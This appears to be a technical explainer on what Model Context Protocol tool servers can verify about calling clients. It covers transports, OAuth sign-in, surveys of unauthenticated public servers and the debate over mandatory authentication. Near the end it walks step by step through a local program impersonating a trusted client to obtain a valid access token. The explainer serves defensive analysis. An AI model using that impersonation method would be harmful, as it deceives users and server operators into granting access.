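# What Model Context Protocol servers can and cannot verify about their clients

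## How an AI application calls a tool server

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI applications use outside tools, for example to search a file store, query a database or create a calendar entry. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon now build products on it. The latest revision came out on 28 July 2026. At that point, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers were downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month, and the directory for Anthropic's assistant listed over 950 servers. Downloads include automated installations, so the download count is a poor guide to how many servers are running.

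Every call involves a host, a client and a server. The *host* is the AI application that a person or company runs, such as a chat program or a code editor. It contains a language model and one or more *clients*, each of which sends requests to one server. The *server* offers tools and carries out calls to them. An *agent* is a running model that chooses which tools to call and with what arguments. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes a typical deployment as also having sign-in services and, behind the tool servers, databases and internal systems.

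The server has no direct contact with the user or the model. It receives a message, and its operator can learn about the sender only from that message or the channel that delivered it.

### From a question to a tool call

Suppose an employee asks a desktop assistant to find invoice 4417 in the company's file store. The client first sends the file store's server a `tools/list` request to learn which tools it offers. The reply gives each tool's name, a description in plain language and a schema for its arguments. Given that list and the employee's question, the model selects a tool, say `search_files`, and fills in the search text. The client sends this selection to the server as a `tools/call` request. The server runs the search and returns the result to the client, which passes it to the model. The model then either writes an answer or picks another tool.

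These messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a convention by which one program asks another to run a named procedure:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_files",
    "arguments": { "query": "invoice 4417" }
  }
}
```

The response repeats the request's `id` so the client can match the two. The client picks the `id`, which only has to differ from those of its other unanswered requests, so it does not identify the sender.

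The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its own reading of the situation. The page recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call and that hosts show confirmation prompts. MCP's rules use "should" for recommendations like these, "must" for requirements and "may" for options. The prompt appears inside the host, and the request has no standard field for reporting it. The server therefore gets the same message whether the employee read the prompt carefully, clicked through it or never saw one.

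A server can answer a call with a question, such as whether the user really wants to delete three files, by returning a reply of type `input_required` instead of a result. The client collects the answer and sends the original call again under a new `id`, with the answer attached. The server then has an answer marked "accept", but the client wrote that mark.

### Two ways to carry the message

The Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) page defines one of MCP's two standard transports, stdio (short for standard input and output). The client launches the server as a subprocess, normally on the user's own machine. It writes messages to the server's input, one per line, and reads the replies from the server's output. Stdio has no headers and no MCP sign-in. The server should take any credentials it needs from its environment, such as an access key the user stored in the settings. Its caller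 is whatever process started it, and the operating system, not MCP, controls which processes can do that.

With *Streamable HTTP*, the server runs independently, often on another company's machines, and serves many clients. The client sends each message as a separate HTTP POST to a single web address. The server answers with one JSON object or with a stream of events that normally ends with the response. Any program that can reach the address can send a well-formed request, so identifying the caller is much harder than when the server runs as a subprocess.

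The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) page requires servers to make one check on where a request comes from. They must validate the `Origin` header, in which a web browser names the site behind a request, and refuse the request if the origin is invalid. This prevents DNS rebinding, an attack in which a malicious website points its own domain name at the visitor's machine so that the browser sends commands to a server running there. The check works mainly on requests from browsers, because other programs can omit the header or put anything in it. Servers "should" also implement proper authentication, which establishes who or what sent a request, but they are not required to.

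### The same call before and after July 2026

MCP's revisions go by date, and the two most recent handle the opening of a conversation very differently. Under revision 2025-11-25 the client had to begin with a handshake, which the Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025) page sets out. Over HTTP, the assistant in the example would first send this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: files.example.com
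Authorization: Bearer (access token)
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 6, "method": "initialize",
 "params": {
   "clientInfo": {"name": "DeskAssistant", "version": "3.1"},
   "capabilities": {},
   "protocolVersion": "2025-11-25"}}
```

The server replied with its own version and capabilities. It could also assign a session ID, a string that the client then had to repeat on every later request, as the Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025) page required. After a short notification that it was ready, the client could make its call:

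```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: files.example.com
Authorization: Bearer (access token)
MCP-Session-Id: 5f0c2e9a-71d4-4b08
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2025-11-25
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "search_files",
            "arguments": {"query": "invoice 4417"}}}
```

This second message does not describe the calling program, so the server had to store the handshake and look it up by session ID.

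Revision 2026-07-28 has neither handshake nor session. The whole exchange is one request:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: files.example.com
Authorization: Bearer (access token)
Mcp-Name: search_files
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "search_files",
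   "arguments": {"query": "invoice 4417"},
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
       {"name": "DeskAssistant", "version": "3.1"},
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28"}}}
```

The change was meant to make servers easier to scale. Companies run many copies of a server behind a load balancer, which spreads requests among them. With sessions, either each client had to keep using the copy that had opened its session, or all the copies had to share a store of sessions. The Model Context Protocol maintainers explained in their release-candidate announcement (2026) that any copy can now answer any request.

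The change also means that a server must not rely on earlier requests over the same connection to identify the client, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026). The list of tools it offers may depend on the permissions sent with a request but must not vary between connections. Servers that need memory between calls, to keep a shopping cart for example, return an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The *Tools* page advises servers with authentication to check on every call that the caller has permission to use that identifier. On a server without authentication, anyone who has the identifier can use the cart.

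Both formats remain in use. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) page, a server may support both at one address. This is useful because a client that supports only the older revision fails against a server that supports only the newer one. Anthropic was still rolling out support in its own products on release day.

The fields in these requests differ a good deal in what stands behind them:

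| Field | Revision | Status | What the server can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `clientInfo` | both | declared by the client | nothing beyond its format |
| Client capabilities | both | declared by the client | in 2026-07-28, that the field is present |
| Protocol version | both | declared by the client, checked by the server | that it supports the version; in 2026-07-28, also that header and body agree |
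| Tool name and arguments | both | declared by the client, checked by the server | that the tool exists and the arguments are valid |
| `Mcp-Method`, `Mcp-Name` | 2026-07-28 | declared by the client, checked by the server | that they match the body |
| `MCP-Session-Id` | 2025-11-25 | issued and checked by the server | that it belongs to an open session |
| `Origin` | both | checked by the server | that the named website is an allowed one |
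| `Authorization` | both | protected by a credential | that the access token is valid and meant for this server |

`clientInfo` is the weakest entry in the table, although it looks like an identity. The *Overview* warns that the sender reports it and the protocol does not verify it. The field is meant for display, logging and debugging, and servers should not base security decisions on it. A hostile program can send the name "DeskAssistant" just as the real one does. The field is also less dependable for logging than it used to be, because the 2025-11-25 handshake had to include it, whereas clients now only "should" send it, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* page. The sample request in the release-candidate announcement includes `clientInfo` in `_meta` but omits the required version and capabilities, so a conforming server would reject it.

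The server must reject any request whose headers don't match its body. Gateways and load balancers read the headers to route traffic without opening the body, while the server acts on the body, so a request that named a harmless tool in the headers and a dangerous one in the body could get past a gateway's rules. A client that puts the same false information in both places still passes, because the check detects only mismatches. The older revision did not require servers to make this comparison, so a gateway that enforces rules on these headers should reject requests that declare an older version or none.

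### How the client obtains its token

The `Authorization` line carries an access token, a credential that the client attaches to show that someone granted it access. MCP's procedure for getting a token follows OAuth 2.1, a standard for letting a program act on a person's behalf without learning the person's password. The procedure applies to HTTP and, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* page, is optional, so a server may accept the requests above without a token.

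*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) matches the four roles in OAuth to the parts of MCP. The user, who owns the files, is the *resource owner*. The MCP client is the OAuth *client*. The *authorization server* asks the user for consent and issues tokens. A separate organization may run it, such as the identity provider that a company already uses for staff logins. The tool server is the *resource server*, which holds the files and checks tokens but does not issue them.

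The flow starts with a refusal. The assistant has no token yet, so it sends its request without one, and the file store answers:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer scope="files:read",
  resource_metadata="https://files.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp"
```

The `scope` is a named permission, here for reading files. The address leads to a document in which the file store lists the authorization servers it accepts. The client picks one and fetches that server's description, which gives the web addresses for the remaining steps. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) page requires the client to discard a description whose stated issuer differs from the one the client looked up. Otherwise an attacker's site could pose as a trusted authorization server.

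Next the client needs an ID that the authorization server will recognize. The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) page lists three options in order of preference. If the two sides have an existing relationship, the client uses an ID that its developer or user registered beforehand. Otherwise, it can present a web address as its ID, and the authorization server reads the client's name and permitted return addresses from a document there. The third option, now deprecated, is for the client to register automatically at that point. Dissanayaka points out that a web address identifies a client without authenticating a particular running copy of it.

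The client then opens the authorization server in the employee's browser. The employee logs in, sees a page naming the client and approves the request. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a short-lived code, and the client exchanges the code for a token.

Before opening the browser, the client generates a random secret and sends only its SHA-256 hash, from which nobody can feasibly recover the secret. The client reveals the secret when it redeems the code, so a thief who intercepts only the code cannot use it. The client also names the tool server it wants the token for, and the authorization server should bind the token to that server. Since July 2026, the client must also check the issuer's name in the authorization response if one is included. This guards against mix-ups in which a client that deals with many authorization servers sends one server's code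 to another.

Most of these checks protect the user and the client from impostors. The tool server does little in the middle of the flow, and at the end it receives the token as a string in a header. On every request, it must confirm that the token is valid, unexpired and meant for this server. If the token is valid but its scopes do not cover the operation, the server should return a 403 error that names the missing scopes. The client can then ask the authorization server for a new token that covers both its earlier scopes and the missing ones.

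### Five questions about a request

After the assistant gets its token and repeats the call for invoice 4417, the file store's operator might ask five questions about the request.

1. Which program sent it? `clientInfo` contains a name of the client's choosing. The client ID from registration is a separate piece of evidence, and its worth depends on how the client obtained it.
2. Which user and which agent does it act for? The token may lead back to an approval that an employee gave in a browser. The standard request fields describe the client program and have no place for the agent running inside the host.
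3. Is this particular call allowed? The employee approved `files:read` before the model had chosen what to search for.
4. Is the message unaltered? Comparing headers with body exposes a change to one of them, but not a consistent change to both, and many arguments appear only in the body.
5. Can anyone prove later who sent it? A server may be quite sure of the sender at the moment of the call and still have nothing to show a third party except its own logs, which it could have written itself.

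## Whether servers authenticate their callers at all

The file store's operator can begin to answer these questions only if the server asks callers for a credential, and MCP leaves that decision to whoever builds or runs the server. The requirements on the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* page for revision 2026-07-28 begin with the sentence "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations." For implementations that do support it, the rules depend on the transport:

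- Over HTTP, they "should" follow MCP's OAuth procedure.
- Over stdio, they "should not" follow it and should take credentials from their environment instead.
- Over any other transport, they "must" follow established security practice for that transport.

The developer of an HTTP server therefore decides whether to authorize callers and, if so, whether to use OAuth. A server that accepts a fixed API key instead of OAuth tokens goes against a recommendation but breaks no requirement. The page also contains many "must" rules, such as the rule that a server must reject tokens meant for other servers, but they apply only if the developer has adopted the OAuth procedure.

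The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* page recommends authentication and advises a server running on the user's own machine to accept connections only from that machine. Both are "should" rules. A public server that runs tools for any program that requests them can still satisfy every "must" in the standard.

### The rule through five revisions

MCP originally had no authorization procedure. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now hosts the protocol, its designers had in mind one AI application communicating with a local server process over stdio. The protocol's *Overview* of November 2024 left authentication and authorization out of the core standard, but clients and servers could negotiate their own methods. The maintainers invited readers to discuss what to add later.

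The revision of 26 March 2025 introduced OAuth 2.1 for HTTP servers, and the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) page for that revision already included the sentence that still makes authorization optional today. Developers had to use OAuth 2.1 only if they adopted MCP's authorization procedure, so *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is only conditionally right to describe the revision as making OAuth 2.1 mandatory for HTTP authentication. Adopting the procedure could also mean running an authorization server, because clients looked for the sign-in and token addresses on the tool server's own domain.

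In June 2025 the maintainers separated the two jobs. The Model Context Protocol's list of changes (2025) for that revision classified tool servers as OAuth resource servers, which they still are. The Model Context Protocol's June 2025 *Authorization* page (2025) required a server using the procedure to publish a list of the authorization servers it accepted and to refuse tokens issued for any other service. Otherwise, someone could use a token that a user had granted for one service to access another.

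The Model Context Protocol's November 2025 revision kept authorization optional (*Authorization*, 2025). Most of its authorization changes made the procedure easier to use. It recommended web addresses as client IDs and let servers request further scopes when a call needed them (*Key Changes*).

According to the Model Context Protocol's release post (2026), the July 2026 revision removed sessions, added the issuer check and deprecated automatic client registration, which the maintainers plan to remove. It also barred clients from reusing one authorization server's credentials at another. The protocol's *Key Changes* page lists no change that makes authorization compulsory, and its draft list of changes since July contains only minor items. The rules for servers that use OAuth have become much stricter over about twenty months, but the protocol still allows servers with no authentication.

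### What the operating system can tell a stdio server

A stdio server has no MCP credential to check, but it can get some information from the operating system. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) points out that such a server runs under the local user's identity and inherits that user's files and environment. The server can look up which account it is running under, and it can usually also find the process that started it and that process's program file. If a desktop assistant launched the server directly, that process is the assistant.

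Users commonly install these servers as packages and start them through a launcher such as `npx` or `uvx`, so the server's immediate parent may be the launcher or a command shell. The server then has to look further up the chain of parent processes to find the host. Some hosts are themselves scripts, in which case the program file is only the Python or Node.js interpreter. A malicious program under the same account can also start its own copy of the server, or start the genuine assistant with altered settings. The account is the same in all these cases. The operating system also doesn't record which agent inside the host chose a call, or whether the user approved it.

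A server can't use credentials from its environment to identify the program that launched it. A key stored there normally identifies the user to the service behind the server, such as a code-hosting site. The process that launches the server supplies the key, so its presence shows only that the launcher could read the user's settings.

All this matters less than it would on a network, because a hostile program running under the user's account can often read the user's files without the server's help. It matters more on systems that restrict what each program may read, because the server may have access that the hostile program lacks.

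According to the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* page, the stdio message format also works unchanged over Unix domain sockets, which connect processes on one machine, and over TCP, the ordinary network connection. A server using a Unix domain socket can still find out from the operating system which account the client is running under, but over TCP it gets only a network address. Anything that can reach the TCP port can send the server commands. The "must" for other transports applies here, although the standard leaves the choice of security practice to the developer.

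### How many public servers are open

In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues, mostly at Fudan University, published the largest census of authentication on remote MCP servers. They searched FOFA and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected machines, for signs of MCP such as the session header or the string `tools/call`, and excluded ordinary web pages. After removing repeats of the same IP address and port, they had 28,715 candidate endpoints. A script sent each one an `initialize` request, the opening handshake in older revisions of the protocol. They counted the 7,973 that returned a valid MCP reply as live servers.

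Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) exposed their tools with no authentication. Another 2,312 (29.00%) used a static token or API key, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth.

Two researchers independently checked whether a random sample of 100 live servers were MCP servers and found one false positive, a service that imitated the handshake but offered no valid tools. The true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as about 5%, which would not change the overall findings. They did not check whether the script had sorted the servers into the right authentication groups.

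Duplicates are a bigger problem. When Zhou and colleagues examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers more closely, they set aside 387 as redundant, for instance because several addresses led to one deployment. If duplicates are about as common in the other groups, the census covers far fewer than 7,973 separate deployments. The open share would also change if duplicates are more or less common among open servers than among protected ones. The script kept only endpoints that gave a well-formed MCP reply, so it may also have dropped some protected servers that refused the handshake with a plain HTTP error, which would make the open share look too high.

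Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most looked like tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. They don't give the sample size, so this finding can't be used to estimate the proportion among all open servers. But one server in the sample exposed a company's customer-relationship database, which its owners had meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The researchers reported the vulnerability, and it is now listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-61510.

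Padilla, an independent security researcher, published *Exposed by Design* in August 2026. It reports that 91.8% of the servers tested had no OAuth, and at one point calls this the rate of "unauthenticated servers". The figure looks far worse than the Fudan result mostly because the two studies counted different things.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| Source of candidates | two internet-scanning search engines | eleven sources, including MCP directories, code hosts and certificate logs |
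| Live servers found | 7,973 | 640 over four runs in July 2026 |
| No OAuth | 69.55% of 7,973 | 91.8% of the 414 tested |
| No credential at all | 40.55% of 7,973 | 22.8% of the 464 found in one run |

A server without OAuth may still authenticate callers with an API key. On the stricter measure of no authentication at all, Padilla found a smaller problem than the Fudan group did, with 106 of 464 servers letting callers use tools without any credential.

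Padilla's selection method also raised the 91.8% figure. Padilla confirmed only servers that completed the handshake with an outsider, and did not test those that returned authentication errors. MCP's OAuth procedure requires a token on every HTTP request, including the handshake, so a correctly built OAuth server would reject the scanner's first message and never be tested. The figure therefore describes only servers that let outsiders complete a handshake, and the share of all public servers without OAuth is probably lower.

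It is less clear why the Fudan group found a higher proportion of servers that required no credential. Directories may list better-maintained servers, whereas internet scans also find forgotten ones. The definitions may also differ. Some servers show their list of tools to everyone but require a key to run them, and Padilla counted a server as open only if it allowed tool calls without one.

Padilla's paper is also inconsistent. It states that all testing was on servers "with no authentication requirement", but its counts don't support 414 fully open servers. The run that counted fully open servers found 106, and even if all 176 servers that appeared only in other runs were open, the total would be 282. The statement can be right only if it refers to the handshake, or if many servers changed their settings between runs.

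Padilla's other results suggest that open servers may pose a risk even if most of them are tests. Of the 464 servers in the third run, 193 (41.6%) had disappeared three days later, which fits with many being short-lived experiments. However, only nine (22%) of the 41 servers rated critical had disappeared. Across the 640 servers, Padilla also counted 687 tools whose names or descriptions advertised the ability to run system commands, and reports that none of them required authentication. Padilla identified these tools largely from what servers advertised, so it is uncertain how many would actually execute a stranger's command. If even a small share would, a server set up as a test may still give outsiders control of the machine it runs on.

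Neither study weights servers by use, so an abandoned demonstration counts as much as a service with a million users. Both cover only part of the public internet. A search by the scanning company Censys, cited by Padilla, returned about 21,000 MCP endpoints there in May 2026. This kind of survey cannot reach servers inside company networks. Both sets of scans also predate the July 2026 revision, so they don't measure servers built for it.

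### Should the protocol require authentication?

One argument for leaving authorization optional is that MCP runs in many different settings. A local stdio server has little use for a browser sign-in. A remote server may sit behind a company gateway that has already authenticated the caller. A server that offers public documentation may have no reason to know who is reading it. The Agentic AI Foundation describes authorization in MCP as resting on trust relationships that often span several systems and organizations, and no single server controls all of these. According to the protocol's documentation, "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level."

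That last point is weaker than it seems, because MCP requires the `Origin` check even though a written standard can't force anyone's code to perform it. The limit matters more for principles such as user consent, because users consent inside the host, where the server can't see it. Authentication is much easier to verify, because an outsider can send a request without a credential and see whether the server refuses it. Both surveys worked roughly this way.

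The point about local servers is sound, but it only justifies exempting stdio, which the existing rules already treat separately. Gateways are a better reason for flexibility. A rule could allow for them by requiring some component to authenticate the caller before a remote server runs a tool, without specifying which one. Relying on a server's surroundings without such a rule is dangerous. The owners of the exposed customer database thought of it as internal, but it was reachable from the internet.

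The remaining servers are open on purpose, but they can also become a risk. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, guidance published by the US National Security Agency (NSA) in May 2026, gives an example. A developer might put up a simple weather server without restrictions, and someone might later adapt it to handle sensitive data about users at a location. Nothing in the protocol would prompt anyone to revisit the decision to leave it open.

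More broadly, the NSA complains that MCP spread faster than its security model developed. At the time of the guidance, which cites the November 2025 revision, implementers could decide whether to tie a session to an identity. The agency adds that many implementations omit authentication, and that those with it often fail to distinguish between permissions, such as permission to read a record and permission to delete it. It gives no figures, though the census from the same month supports the claim about missing authentication. The removal of sessions in July made the complaint's wording outdated, but a server still gets no verified identity unless it requires a credential.

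The June 2025 text of the core specification already required servers to reject expired tokens, and required authorization servers to replace the refresh tokens (credentials for obtaining new access tokens) of clients that can't keep a secret. The agency therefore goes too far when it states that the specification has no mandatory rules for managing tokens over their lifetime. These requirements bind only people who adopt the procedure, so objecting to the word "optional" would have been a stronger criticism.

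Most of the NSA's recommendations are for organizations that deploy MCP. The agency advises them to regularly scan their networks for MCP servers that need no login or were installed without approval, to prefer a local server when handling private data, and to log each tool call with its parameters and the identities involved. It also wants clearer protocol specifications and suggests signing messages. It notes that the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group under the standards body OASIS, has raised closely related concerns about the scope of access, trust boundaries and misuse of agents. Mandatory authentication would only partly address these concerns, because an agent can still misuse a valid credential.

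Krakauer and Schaad (2026), in *Where Does MCP Security End?*, come closest to a method for dividing responsibility. They assign each risk in the OWASP MCP Top 10, a list compiled by security specialists, to the server, a gateway or the protocol. For each risk they ask, among other things, whether a developer can write a test proving that a defence works, and whether an attacker can get around the defence without exploiting a bug. They assign five of the ten risks to the server, two to a gateway and three to the protocol.

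Responsibility for insufficient authentication and authorization falls to the server, with high confidence. Code can check a token predictably, and a correct check can't be bypassed. The three protocol risks, by contrast, all arise because a model reads data and instructions in the same stream of text, which no server developer can change. On this analysis, missing authentication is among the most fixable problems in MCP, and the server developer should fix it.

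But the study shows only that developers can fix the problem. Krakauer and Schaad deliberately take the server developer's point of view and propose no changes to the specification, so their study can't settle whether the protocol should require authentication. Their evidence also comes from a single case, a file-transfer server that an enterprise team built under strict security governance. Teams like that are unlikely to put an open server on the internet by accident. The 3,233 open servers in the census belong to other people, and a different entry on the list may suit some of them better. In this scheme, the gateway is responsible for "shadow" servers, which run outside an organization's oversight, because their developers may not know or care that anyone can reach them.

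The security company Akamai took a harsher view of the July 2026 revision shortly before its release. It argued that the stateless design leaves developers *entirely* responsible for building critical security boundaries, but credited the update with eliminating weak authentication methods. Both claims are too strong. The revision itself requires some protections, such as the issuer check and the comparison of headers with the body, and it doesn't eliminate weak authentication because it allows servers to use no authentication at all.

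Padilla's proposal is the most practical. The official software kits would switch OAuth on by default for HTTP servers, and the specification would require a deliberate setting to turn it off. Developers could still leave public servers open by using that setting. Padilla compares the situation to Elasticsearch and Redis, databases that shipped with open network access by default and later needed a large clean-up. The comparison is reasonable because in both cases developers who kept the defaults got an open server. However, a new default wouldn't help servers that are already running, and a developer in a hurry could turn it off.

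Padilla also suggests that MCP directories display whether each server authenticates its callers. Firmly requiring remote servers to do so would make these labels more useful, because directories and host makers could then refuse servers that don't comply. They would have to test each server instead of trusting what it advertises. Of the 1,118 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely, 32 required no authentication, and all 119 that they could test in full had at least one security flaw.

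## Which program is calling

Suppose the file store's operator turns on sign-in and wants to admit only one program, a popular code editor called Larch. When a request seems to come from Larch, the sender may only have written "Larch" in it, or the authorization server may have issued the token under Larch's client ID. The operator cares whether the code Larch's developers wrote is running on the employee's machine. MCP lets the server read the name, and often the ID, but defines no way to check the code.

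### The name a client gives itself

A client gives its name in the `clientInfo` field, which is unverified. The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 text advises servers not to change their behaviour based on this field. A server that uses it to hide a delete tool from unfamiliar clients goes against this advice, even if its developer considers this a convenience.

*Make MCP Stateless* (Hefner and Roth, 2025), the proposal that removed the opening handshake, required clients to send `clientInfo` with every request and servers to reject requests without it. The maintainers relaxed the requirement on clients to a "should" before release, and a user or developer may configure a client not to send the field. The proposal is still marked "Final" with its old wording, so a server built from it will reject requests that the standard allows. Servers built with the official TypeScript kit follow the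 released text; according to the Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, they answer requests that lack the field but reject a malformed value.

Making `clientInfo` compulsory would not have made it better evidence, because an impostor would fill it in. The field is still useful when nobody has a reason to lie. If a fault appears only in requests that name version 3.1 of Larch, the operator has a good idea of where to look. But `clientInfo` doesn't pass through the authorization server, and MCP doesn't require the name in it to match the client that received the token from that server.

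### What registration establishes

The client ID is better evidence because an authorization server links it to a name, which it shows on the consent page, and to a list of redirect addresses where it may send the sign-in code. The tool server gets the ID only if the authorization server writes it into the token or reports it on request, so the tool server depends on whatever the authorization server was able to check.

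With pre-registration, a developer registers the client with the authorization server in advance. *Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD* (Parecki, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the developer opens an account, enters the program's name, logo and redirect addresses, and receives a client ID. The authorization server then has a record of who is responsible for the client, and that record is as reliable as the server's checks on the account. Google and Salesforce can insist on pre-registration because developers have to go to them for access.

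The Model Context Protocol describes two ways for clients to use pre-registration. Larch's developers can build a client ID into the program, or the user can register a client and paste its details into Larch's settings. If the user registers the client, the record can be traced to the user but provides no evidence about Larch. Neither method suits an open network of clients and servers. Carleton and Parecki (2025) point out in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* that a server may not exist when a client ships.

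An authorization server can also issue a client secret, a password that the client sends when it redeems a code. If Larch were a web service, its developers could keep the secret on their own machines, and a correct secret would be good evidence that the request came from them. But Larch is a desktop program, so every copy would have to contain the secret, and anyone who downloads Larch can search its files or watch what it sends. Encrypting the secret doesn't help, because the program also needs the key. Giving each installed copy its own secret prevents one leak from exposing every copy, but the authorization server must then identify the program before issuing it a secret, which is the original problem.

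In OAuth, a *public client* is a program that can't keep a secret. The random secret it generates for each sign-in shows only that the program redeeming the code is the one that began the sign-in. An impostor that begins its own sign-in passes this test, just as Larch does.

Dynamic Client Registration removes the advance arrangement. Larch sends the authorization server a name, a logo and its redirect addresses, and the server replies with a new client ID and perhaps a secret. The request needs no credential, because unknown clients must be able to register. Registration therefore shows the authorization server only that somebody could reach its registration page. Another program can send the same name and logo, and the user will see an identical consent page. Parecki concludes that the authorization server cannot detect the impersonation and that the redirect address is its only clue to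 who is asking.

Automatic registration is also a nuisance to administer. *Evolving OAuth Client Registration in the Model Context Protocol*, a post on the Model Context Protocol blog (Carleton, 2025), notes that each installed copy typically gets its own ID, so an administrator may find hundreds or thousands of records for one program. Administrators can't easily tell which ones to delete. If the authorization server deletes one that is still in use, the user ends up on an error page and the client receives no explanation. An administrator also can't approve Larch in advance, because its ID doesn't exist until it registers.

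Under the Model Context Protocol's new deprecation policy, the maintainers must wait at least twelve months from July 2026 before removing automatic registration, so authorization servers may keep offering it well into 2027.

Its replacement is the Client ID Metadata Document, which turns the client ID into a web address. Larch's developers might publish this file:

```json
{
  "client_id": "https://larch.example/oauth/client.json",
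  "client_name": "Larch",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "none"
}
```

When Larch presents the address as its client ID, the authorization server downloads the file over HTTPS. The server must check that the file's `client_id` matches the address exactly and that its list of redirect addresses includes the one in the current request. This confirms that whoever controls the address on larch.example published this name and these redirect addresses. The program making the request may still have no connection with larch.example, because the file is public and anyone can quote its address.

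For a web application, the redirect address mostly solves this problem. If the file listed only `https://larch.example/callback`, an impostor could start a sign-in under Larch's ID, but the code would go to Larch's own site. The example uses 127.0.0.1, a *loopback* address, also called localhost. On every computer it refers to that computer itself, so Larch's developers don't control it the way they control larch.example.

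Even so, an authorization server can base a policy on the domain. It can block some domains and ask for extra confirmation the first time a new one appears. A company can approve Larch's address before any employee installs the program, and the ID stays the same across machines and authorization servers. Parecki, who helped write the draft standard for these documents, acknowledges that an attacker can register a lookalike domain, and that an authorization server that accepts every address without a policy is about as exposed to impersonation as it was before.

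The standard is still changing. MCP's July 2026 revision cites the first working-group draft (00), but *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026) had reached draft 03 by November. The draft bans shared secrets from the metadata document, since anyone can read it, but allows public keys. If a client's developers keep the matching private key on a server, the client can sign its token requests and the authorization server can check the signature. According to the draft, the method suits clients with a stable public web presence better than, say, a program still in development on a laptop.

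### An unknown program posing as Larch

Suppose an employee installs a free log viewer from an unknown developer, and the program tries to access the file store by identifying itself as Larch. The authorization server supports metadata documents, and the operator's list of approved clients contains only Larch's address.

1. The log viewer starts listening on port 3000 of the employee's machine.
2. It opens the browser at the authorization server, giving Larch's web address as its client ID and `http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback` as the redirect address. It also sends the hash of a random secret that it has just generated.
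3. The authorization server downloads the genuine file from larch.example. The ID matches, the redirect address is on the list and the domain is approved.
4. The employee sees a page naming Larch and clicks "approve".
5. The authorization server sends the browser to port 3000, where the log viewer collects the code.
6. The log viewer exchanges the code and its secret for an access token.

The file store now receives a valid token that the authorization server issued under Larch's ID. If the log viewer also writes "Larch" in `clientInfo`, everything in the request is consistent. Carleton and Parecki describe this attack in the proposal that brought metadata documents to MCP. They warn that it is hard to detect because the authorization server gets the correct file and the user sees the correct name.

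In their description, the attacker has to use the same port as the genuine client. The log viewer can easily do this by waiting until Larch isn't using the port. It may not even need the same port. The general OAuth rules that Parecki and Smith follow make an exception for loopback addresses, because desktop programs often take whichever port is free. An authorization server that applies the exception will accept any port.

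The other registration methods do no better against a program that is already on the machine:

| Method | What the log viewer presents | What the authorization server can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-registration | Larch's ID, copied from Larch's program files | nothing unusual |
| Dynamic Client Registration | a fresh registration under the name "Larch" | a new ID, as with any new copy of Larch |
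| Metadata document | Larch's public web address | nothing unusual |

Parecki thinks metadata documents leave desktop programs no worse off than automatic registration did. That is true of the sign-in itself, but metadata documents have a small disadvantage afterwards. Automatic registration gives the log viewer its own ID, so if the operator later works out which ID it was, the authorization server can cancel it without affecting genuine copies of Larch. With a metadata document, the log viewer and Larch share an ID, so cancelling it would affect both.

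In the July 2026 revision, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* says that authorization servers must clearly display the host name of the redirect address, and should show an additional warning when a client has only localhost addresses. Showing the host name helps if the code is about to go to a stranger's website, but for the log viewer it is 127.0.0.1, the same as for the real Larch. The warning also appears for the real Larch, so most people will probably learn to click through it. An attentive employee might be suspicious if the request appeared while Larch was closed, but the log viewer can wait until Larch is open.

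Metadata documents help against an attacker who has no program on the employee's machine and can only send the employee a link. With automatic registration, the attacker can register a client named "Larch" whose redirect address is the attacker's own website. If the employee follows the link and approves, the authorization code goes to that site. If the attacker uses Larch's metadata document instead, the authorization server refuses the request because the document doesn't list the attacker's website. The attacker would have to publish a separate document, perhaps at larch-login.example, and the operator's list doesn't include that domain.

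Carleton ranks impersonation attacks by how hard they are to carry out. Getting someone to click a link and consent is easy, getting them to run a malicious program is harder, and getting a trusted authority to sign that program is much harder still. With metadata documents and a sensible domain policy, the attacker has to get the user to run a malicious program rather than just click a link and consent.

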